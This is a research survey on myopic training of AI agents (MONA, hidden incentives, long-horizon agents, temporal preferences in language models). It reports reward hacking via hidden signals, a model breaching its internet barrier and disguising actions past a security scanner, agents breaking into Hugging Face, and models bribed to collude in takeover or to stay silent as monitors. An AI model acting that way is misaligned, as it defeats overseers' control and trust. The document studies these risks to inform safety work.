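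A slightly longer horizon doesn't necessarily improve an agent's results. *MONA* gives a counterexample with two paths. The first gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, for a total of 91. The second gives −1, then 10, then −100, for a total of −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes the second because its two-step total is 9, compared with −9 for the first. The one-step agent does better only by luck, but the example rules out a general proof that each extra step of foresight improves the result.

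The researchers expect MONA to reduce performance when the reward is accurate and the overseer can't understand the best plans. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging than it seemed. Lee studied the move for a long time, and the commentators found it unusual but partly saw its point. People understood some of the new openings introduced by Go programs after seeing about ten further moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. Filan proposed training a Go program using approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions, to measure how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner thought this was a great experiment.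 It would test competitiveness well because Go has an exact score, so an advantage for MONA could not come from fixing a flawed reward.

Lindner is optimistic because he thinks people can recognise a good plan more easily than they can think of one. When he advises students, he often recognises excellent research proposals that he would not have come up with. He expected that approval from strong researchers could train an agent to do research much better than he can, perhaps well enough to automate alignment work. He did not claim that MONA would match a far-sighted agent trained on a reward that captured exactly what people wanted.

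Collecting approval also costs money. Lindner agreed with Filan that it probably costs more than a one-step method saves on computation by not passing rewards back through a long task. MONA may recover some of this cost because an agent that learns good first steps early spends more of its training in promising situations.

Developers can reduce the number of judgements by making each step longer. An overseer could approve a week of the email model's work at once instead of approving each email. But the model would then have a week in which to do something the overseer can't detect or undo. Lindner recommended the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic harm or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover.

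A better forecaster can make MONA less safe. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based their approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the decision-making model read each summary. This gave them more accurate information about the final decision, but it also rewarded the agent for any hidden signal the copy responded to, and the agent soon began to pass on nationality again.

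Filan pointed out that partial knowledge can be worse than either ignorance or full understanding. An overseer who can't see that a summary will lead to high scores gives it no extra approval, and one who sees both the high scores and the hidden signal rejects it. The danger comes from an overseer who correctly predicts the high scores but doesn't notice that the hidden signal produces them. Lindner thought a person who imagines the consequences step by step was unlikely to make this mistake. He agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where traders bet on the final score and some of them may notice the hidden signal.

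If the overseer runs the whole task in the real world and bases approval on the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same performance and the same incentive to cheat. So a developer can't safely make MONA more competitive by giving the overseer just any information that improves its forecasts.

The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems. They thought developers could still mostly detect and correct cheating by those systems. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but had not achieved one, partly because training language models over many steps was much harder when the project began. Both language-model tasks have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to contain a tempting trick. The experiments are good evidence that a short horizon can remove the incentive for such tricks without ruining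 performance, but weak evidence about a two-year negotiation, where an overseer would have to judge hundreds of emails correctly.

### Short-sighted learners that act for later reward

MONA depends on a one-step objective really removing the reward for patience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether it does. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round:

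| | It defects now | It cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| It cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives the agent half a point more in the present round. But an agent that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. One would expect an agent with a discount factor of zero to learn to defect.

REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them, almost always produced this result. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, much as the developers of the stamp collectors did. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but agents in large populations often ended up cooperating. More frequent replacement also made cooperation more likely.

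One cause was that selection covered a longer period than each agent's own learning. An agent that cooperates throughout the period before a replacement ends with a higher reward than one that always defects, so selection copies the cooperator. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced selection with a second use of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over a set number of rounds. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the total covered more than one round.

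Population-based training produced cooperation even when it replaced agents after every round, so the cooperation must have had another cause. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so its present reward is likely to be 0, while a habitual defector's is likely to be −½. Selection compares these rewards and copies the cooperator, although the cooperator would have earned more this round by defecting.

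This second cause can mislead a single agent even without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They set the discount factor to zero and made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds.

The agent can get stuck in a cycle of cooperating and defecting. While it mostly cooperates, cooperating earns about 0 and an occasional random defection earns ½. After enough random defections, its estimate for defecting rises above its estimate for cooperating, and it switches to defecting. Each defection then follows another and earns −½, so the estimate for defecting falls and the agent switches back. It never compares the two actions after the same previous move, which would show that defecting always gives a higher immediate reward.

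The agents in the selection experiments had no knowledge of the future, since each was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The way training compared them led them to behave as if they were investing in the next round. They are the reverse of the agent Hubinger described, which understands the long run but doesn't act for its sake.

Developers who call a training process myopic have to consider how they choose between trained models as well as how they update each one. In *MONA*, the researchers chose training settings that worked for both methods and did not tune them to maximise a particular score.

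Krueger and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which the agents move to a different copy of the game after every round. An agent that cooperates earns the extra point for whichever agent plays that copy next, so it gains no advantage over the others. In most cases, this reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. But with only ten agents and replacement after every round, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

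The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, which was closer to a real application. Its recommender learned to predict what users would click on, and it could raise its accuracy either by predicting better or by changing who used the service and what interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built these effects into the simulation, so the result shows that a training method can amplify them but is little evidence of how large they would be in a real news service.

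### A million moves by workers that make one each

Developers can also give a model a shorter task without changing its training. HCH would give such tasks to copies of a person. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave them to language models solving the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

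If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, its chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 0.999 to the power of 1,048,575, or less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Even if it averages one mistake per million moves, its chance is only about 35%.

Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a language model for each move. The model received the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. It had to return the next move and the resulting arrangement. A program then passed both to the next call.

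They corrected errors by voting. For each move, the system asked the model again and again until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / [ 1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ ]

The chance of getting through the whole puzzle then rises very quickly with k:

| Required lead k | 99% accuracy per vote | 99.9% accuracy per vote |
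|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If something about one arrangement confuses the model every time, more votes won't correct the error. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded such answers and asked the model again, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

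With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

Voting becomes far more expensive if each call has to produce many moves, because a vote is correct only if the whole sequence is right. By the paper's formula, at 99% accuracy per move, assigning 1,000 moves to each call would cost more than 10,000 times as much as assigning one. The system is therefore affordable in large part because each call has a short horizon.

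The researchers supplied the foresight that the workers lacked. They wrote the strategy into every prompt and decided in advance that each step would move one disk. Language models most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one, but the worker making move 500,000 didn't need to understand why that move would help finish the puzzle. It only had to apply the strategy to the current arrangement of disks.

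One short strategy was enough for more than a million moves, so supplying foresight from outside the system can take very little work when a single rule covers every case. Licence negotiations have no such rule, and a person would have to write a new brief for each email. Somebody would also have to decide which facts about two years of emails to pass on to the next worker, whereas the arrangement of 20 disks fits in a few lines.

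Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle, so their result doesn't show that the system is competitive with other methods. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they let language models divide up the task themselves and vote on the best division, with results they call promising. Some of these models have to judge whether the parts will combine into a solution, so they need some of the foresight that the Hanoi workers didn't need.

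### From accurate steps to finished tasks

If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 steps at 99.9%, and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. A gain in accuracy that looks small on a short test can therefore make the longest feasible task ten times longer. Meyerson and colleagues credit this point to a 2025 paper by Sinha and others, which found that language models fail at long tasks even when given a correct plan.

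Another 2025 study, by Shojaee and others, found that leading models usually solved the Towers of Hanoi with up to five or six disks and almost never with more. One possible explanation is that their reasoning collapses when a problem gets too complex. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the simpler explanation that small random errors add up. It asked models for varying numbers of opening moves in a ten-disk puzzle. The disks had shuffled labels, so the models couldn't recite a memorised solution.

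The prompt also contained an exact procedure. To find which disk to move at move n, the model writes n in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve expected from accumulating errors. The same happened in a task where models chose numbers from a list, again with the procedure supplied.

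The million-move experiment supports the same conclusion. Meyerson and colleagues had each call handle a single move, and the error rate barely changed when they added disks. Longer puzzles were harder for a single model mainly because it had more chances to make a mistake and had to keep track of a growing record of its own moves.

A model that breaks down after a few hundred steps may therefore still understand the plan. Success on a million steps is also poor evidence that any one worker understands it. Neither experiment measures how well models find a plan, because the researchers supplied one. The formula pⁿ also exaggerates the difficulty of work in which people can repair mistakes. For example, a misspelled name in an email doesn't lose the contract, although an early price concession might.

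### Where the foresight has to be when the work is done

The Hanoi workers receive their strategy with every move, but a MONA agent may have to work without its overseer after training. If it then meets a negotiation unlike any it trained on, nobody forecasts the value of its next email, so it has to rely on what it learned. That might be a set of habits the overseer approved of, or it might be the ability to make such forecasts itself. The experiments in *MONA* can't distinguish these two possibilities, because they measured only the agents' behaviour and the tasks were too short.

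In the loan experiment, a source of foresight is easy to miss. The agent's first score penalised references to nationality but did not reward a useful summary, yet the MONA agent passed on enough information for good decisions. Its prompt stated that a later decision-maker would see only the summary, and the underlying model already had information about what matters in a loan application. The agent did not have to learn these things from the overseer's score or MONA's training.

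Lindner told Filan that the team had expected to need a score for including all the relevant information, and was surprised not to need one. Each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts, and the agent could repeat nearly all of them. He expected performance to drop if the application were long and the summary strictly limited, because the agent would have to choose which facts were needed for the later decision.

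## How language models and deployed agents behave

Developers build most agents on language models like the one in the loan experiment, so it matters how short-sighted these models are by default.

### A test that uses a harmless letter

*Steering Behaviour* (2022), by Murphy and a co-author, describes what they believed was the first public experiment to test a machine learning model for myopia. They called a language model myopic if it chooses each token only to do well on that token, and non-myopic if it may accept a worse token now to improve the rest of its answer. They expected models trained on scores for complete answers to be non-myopic.

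In one experiment, researchers asked a model to choose at random between two options, for example an obscene message full of conspiracy theories (A) and a polite greeting (B). They measured only how likely the model was to begin its answer with each letter. The letters themselves are harmless, so the researchers reasoned that a model that favours B must be looking ahead to the text that would follow A.

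The test used 1,088 such prompts, with the options in both orders, and 1,122 controls in which both options were toxic or both were polite. Three of the four InstructGPT models, early OpenAI models trained to follow instructions, clearly favoured the polite option. The GPT-3 models they were based on showed almost no preference. The prompts reused about 32 sets of options in about 25 templates, so they provide less evidence than 1,088 independent prompts would.

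Murphy and the co-author later realised that a myopic model could behave the same way, because the letter A stands next to obscene text in the prompt and a model might avoid anything near such text. They also learned that OpenAI had trained most of these models to reproduce answers that people had written or rated highly, without using reinforcement learning. Such training gives less reason than reinforcement learning would to expect a model to accept a worse token for the sake of later ones.

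They planned a second experiment to separate the two explanations. Some prompts would need only a one-letter answer. Others would imply that the model must then repeat the whole message, for example by asking it to "say" one message if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. If the model avoided the toxic option more strongly when it would have to repeat it, they would count this as non-myopia. If the difference in prompts had no effect, the model would probably be myopic.

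A commenter objected that a pure predictor could also pass this test. Consider three models:

- The first reads a prompt that describes an AI that never says anything offensive, and predicts what comes next.
- The second has learned to imitate the first without needing the prompt.
- The third has learned by reinforcement learning, with a penalty at the end of any conversation in which it says something offensive.

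All three models should avoid the letter A when an obscene message would follow it. The commenter thought we should call all of them myopic or none of them. Murphy replied that the first was consistent with myopia and the third probably wasn't, because only the third had been trained on complete answers. But the models' outputs are the same, so we can only draw this distinction if we know how each was trained. The same problem arises with the two email models, which write identical emails until Evan makes a mistake.

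A footnote to *Steering Behaviour* suggests a better test for models trained only to predict text. Suppose a word appears 10,000 times in the training data. An ordinary sentence follows it 9,999 times, and once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long run of the letter "a", which is very easy to predict. A myopic predictor should give the symbol a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A model that chose the symbol much more often would be giving up accuracy on that prediction to make the later text easier to predict. The training data determine what a myopic predictor would do here, but there is usually no such standard for comparison after reinforcement learning.

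### Money now or money later

Also in 2022, Perez and co-authors tested language models with questions about immediate and delayed rewards. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs similar questions with instructions to answer either as someone who wants immediate gratification or as someone who values long-term benefits. If a model can play both roles, its answer without instructions may show only which role it plays by default.

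*EconEvals* (2025) has models choose between $100 now and some other amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. If a model takes the $100 over $105 in a year but would wait for $110, its choices imply an annual interest rate between 5% and 10%. In the prompt, the model is choosing for a user, so a model whose only objective was to give a good answer now could still recommend waiting, because that is good advice for most users. The test measures how patient the model's advice is and provides little evidence of how far ahead the model's own objective extends.

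Current models give fairly patient answers. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. In the usual formula for such questionnaires, a reward delayed by D days is worth

reward / (1 + kD)

At a discount rate of k = 0.013, roughly the human figure, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today. At k = 0.003, it is worth about $77. But the models' discounting was not stable. Reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model discount delayed money more and an 8-billion-parameter model discount it less.

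Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could reason about a deadline, by offering them a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the first offer met the deadline. The 4-billion-parameter model they studied most closely chose the later offer about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. A model can therefore sound patient without being able to reason about the timing of events.

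Other results make it doubtful that many models have a discount rate. A chooser with a discount rate, whether patient or impatient, should become more willing to wait as the extra payment grows or the delay shrinks. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not choose this way, nor did several models built for step-by-step reasoning.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gave one model a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sooner payment that shrank from 20 cents to 13. Asked to explain its answer, the model wrote that it had no preferences of its own and no use for money, but had recognised a standard psychology experiment and estimated where a typical person would switch to the later payment. If this is true, the model was imitating human impatience, much as the email model imitates Evan. But a model's account of its own reasoning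 may be plausible text rather than an accurate report.

### What a model says, does and values

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. A model's values are distinct from both. They are the goals its decisions serve, and they can't be established from its reports or from a few choices.

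A language model's stated preferences can differ greatly from its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies or saving lives in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

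If the rankings described goals, a model should have tried harder for outcomes it ranked higher. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because judges preferred their entries 76.8% of the time when the prompt just urged them to make an effort. They did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and judges preferred those entries only 40.5% of the time. So a promised consequence can affect a model's work, but the model's stated ranking did not reliably predict which consequences would.

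A poor choice can also come from poor planning. Suppose a model takes too many fish from a shared lake. It may not care about next year's catch, or it may not have worked out that the fish will run out. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations in three games of up to five rounds. Their model of a player values an action at

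immediate gain + δ × value of the best play afterwards

where δ is a discount factor. It also allows the player to ignore later rounds completely on some moves, with a probability ω. A low δ describes a player who consistently gives the future less weight, while a high ω describes one who often fails to look ahead.

Abels and colleagues found that three models appeared to weigh their own payoff and their partner's about equally in questionnaires, but weighed their own almost exclusively in games. The difference remained in the last round, when there were no future rounds to plan for, so short-sighted planning can't fully explain it. Instructions helped, but not reliably. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an estimated weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate values from planning, because different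 combinations of the two can produce the same moves.

A more direct approach is to change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether models act for the sake of reward. In the licence case, developers could lead one copy of the email model to believe that its graders like early discounts and another copy to believe that they dislike them. The two copies should write the same email if the model only imitates Evan, but different emails if it writes to get a high score.

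### Offers from outside the episode

A study by Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to exploit flaws in their tasks to raise their scores. Such a score-seeking model wants only reward in the current episode, so it seems short-sighted, but someone outside the episode might still be able to bribe it.

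Suppose the email model optimizes only the score of the email it is writing. A good email would score 0.9 and one with a needless concession 0.5. The other firm promises that if the model concedes, the firm will one day buy the company, open the training records and change the score to 100.

The model's response depends on its exact objective. If the objective is only the score it receives today, the promise has no value. If the objective is this email's score, whenever anyone assigns it, conceding has an expected score of 0.5 + 99.5q, where q is the model's estimate of the probability that the firm keeps its word. This exceeds the 0.9 expected from refusing once q is above about 0.4%, so even a very unlikely promise is attractive. If the model treats 1 as the highest score that can count, conceding has an expected score of at most 0.5 + 0.5q, and the model should refuse unless q is above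 80%.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that models that respond to retroactive rewards might in effect behave like schemers, helping a future AI take over because they expect it to reward them afterwards. It also mentions a stranger possibility, raised by Carlsmith, in which a myopic model believes that it is already in a simulation run by an AI that took over, and that the simulation rewards it for helping.

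The more ordinary danger arises when a model monitors another copy of itself. A monitor that seeks only its own reward has no reason to protect the other copy, so it should report any misbehaviour it sees. But the other copy might persuade the monitor that a takeover would succeed and that it would be rewarded for staying silent.

There are reasons to expect a model to refuse the offer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many fitness-seeking models will not care what happens years from now, because only fairly immediate consequences affected their training. A model may also not believe the offer. Redwood Research recommends that developers favour models that respond only to incentives the developers provide.

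Keeping models myopic may conflict with making them useful. A model that optimizes for a high score will do careless work wherever nobody can check it. Developers can check the work again months later and base rewards on what they find, but this teaches the model that later events can change its reward. The model would then do better work but be easier to influence with promises about the future.

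Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode's length isn't always obvious. A model that gets a separate reward for checking its own work has started a new episode, even if the conversation continues. If a model believes that its whole deployment shares one reward, its episode could last for months, and seizing control of the reward would become a more realistic plan.

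### Training agents for long tasks

Rohin Shah said in an interview in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over periods of at most a week. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-run goals that lead to seeking power. Redwood Research agrees that short-sighted goals are plausible at the end of training, but doubts that they would last, because one copy of a model might adopt a long-term goal during an ambitious task, or by chance, and spread it to other copies through shared memory.

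In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. It also persisted where earlier models had given up. In one test, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and report the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the internet, then posted its results on GitHub.

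In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, built new tests from these incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it well behaved for longer. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

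A model that works for an hour to post a result is choosing actions for their later effects, so it is not myopic from one action to the next. But everything it did served its current task, including the public post, which followed an instruction. It could still be myopic in the sense Byrnes suggested, planning ahead to complete its task but not choosing actions for their effect on its own future training.

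The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A time horizon measures a model's ability, so we can't infer from it how long the model's training episodes were or how far ahead the model cares about results.

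In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that they seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. That interest led to actions with effects far beyond the test, but the incident does not establish the agents' time horizon, because an agent that wanted only a good score that day could have done the same.

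### Necessary or only convenient?

This evidence leaves open whether agents trained on short horizons could compete. OpenAI compared its long-running model with earlier models, which may have differed in many other ways. A fair test would compare MONA with ordinary training on the same long tasks and account for the resources used to provide approval, but OpenAI's account contains no such comparison.

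Developers have an obvious reason to prefer ordinary training, since a final result can be easier to score than each action that led to it. According to Redwood Research, it is standard practice to give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. In the test of training a small language model, a program can count the steps at the end. An overseer who had to approve each experiment along the way would have to guess which ideas will work, and other participants copied the model's best idea only after they had seen it.

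OpenAI's experience also shows why it is hard to judge which actions to approve. Each step of a plan can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result. An overseer who scores single actions could miss this, just as a monitor of single actions did. A one-step agent would have less reason to make such a plan, but it might still take a harmful step that looked good by itself.

Redwood Research describes an agent that might avoid the tradeoff between safety and performance. Its only goal is a high return on its current action, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from that action onwards. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode and the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return. An agent that aims to maximize the return on each action then behaves exactly like one that aims to maximize reward for the episode, so it should be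 just as useful and would need just as much foresight. Developers could try to produce this agent with MONA by adding approval during training, so that different actions have different returns, and then removing the approval at deployment.

Such an agent might be safer because no single action could take over the world, and its separate actions have less reason to cooperate. Redwood Research puts little trust in this because the arguments that cooperation would be difficult are fragile. It also thinks such an agent is less likely to arise if each action is only one token, because the agent would have too little room to reason about its return.
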